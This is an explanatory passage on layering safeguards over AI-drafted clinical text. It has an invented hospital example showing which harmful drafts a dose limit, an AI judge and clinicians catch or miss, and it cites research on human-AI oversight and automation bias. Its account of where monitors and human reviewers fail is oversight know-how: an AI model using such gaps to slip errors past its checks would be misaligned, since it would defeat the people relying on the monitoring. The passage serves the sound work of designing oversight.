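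### Combining safeguards

Combining safeguards helps most when they miss different errors. In Anthropic's coding experiment, people added little to the monitor because they caught few of the commands it missed.

The hospital might do better by choosing safeguards for different kinds of error. In this invented example, each draft goes through a dose limit, then an AI judge that compares it with the record, then a clinician. The judge catches 80% of the drafts that contradict the record and 37% of the omissions. The clinician catches a third of what remains, or half when the danger depends on a fact outside the record.

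| Kind of error | Harmful drafts | Stopped by dose limit | Stopped by AI judge | Stopped by clinician | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose above the maximum | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicts the record | 30 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Omits something important | 30 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| Depends on a fact outside the record | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 35 | 18 | 27 |

Clinicians with the same catch rates and no other safeguard would let 63 harmful drafts through. The combination reduces this to 27, still above the hospital's limit of ten. Most of the remaining harm comes from omissions and unrecorded facts, so a better dose limit would make no difference. Requiring staff to enter every phone call in the record would help more, because software could then check drafts against it.

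In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues tested how well human and AI judgements combine on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer from three online raters was right 62.5% of the time, and an AI model was right 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the questions, the raters' most common answer was right and the model was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between them would be right 78% of the time.

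The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever did better.

Seeing the model's suggestions made people worse at catching its errors. When raters saw three of the model's candidate answers, their accuracy on the questions it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy on the questions it got right rose, so most of the decline didn't show up in overall accuracy. The researchers didn't compare randomly assigned groups, and they chose tasks on which both people and models made many mistakes. The exact figures may not apply to clinicians, but the pattern fits the evidence on automation bias.

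The hospital has an easier problem, because it doesn't need to know whether the clinician or the AI judge is right. It can let either one stop a draft, if it accepts more false alarms. It can also hide the judge's verdict until the clinician has decided. Shi and colleagues found that errors correlated less between people and models (0.41) than between two models (0.60). A clinician may therefore add more to an AI judge than a second AI judge would, even if the clinician is no more accurate.

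All these safeguards still need people, though often not to approve each output. Pharmacists must set the dose limits and decide who may exceed them. Clinicians must define what a monitor should block, label examples for it and settle disputes about the drafts it stops. If an audit finds a gap between two groups of patients, someone has to judge whether it is unfair. After a failure, investigators need the authority to suspend the system, as AISI did with its riskiest tests. Except in urgent cases, people can take days over these decisions and consult others, which a clinician with half a minute per draft cannot do.
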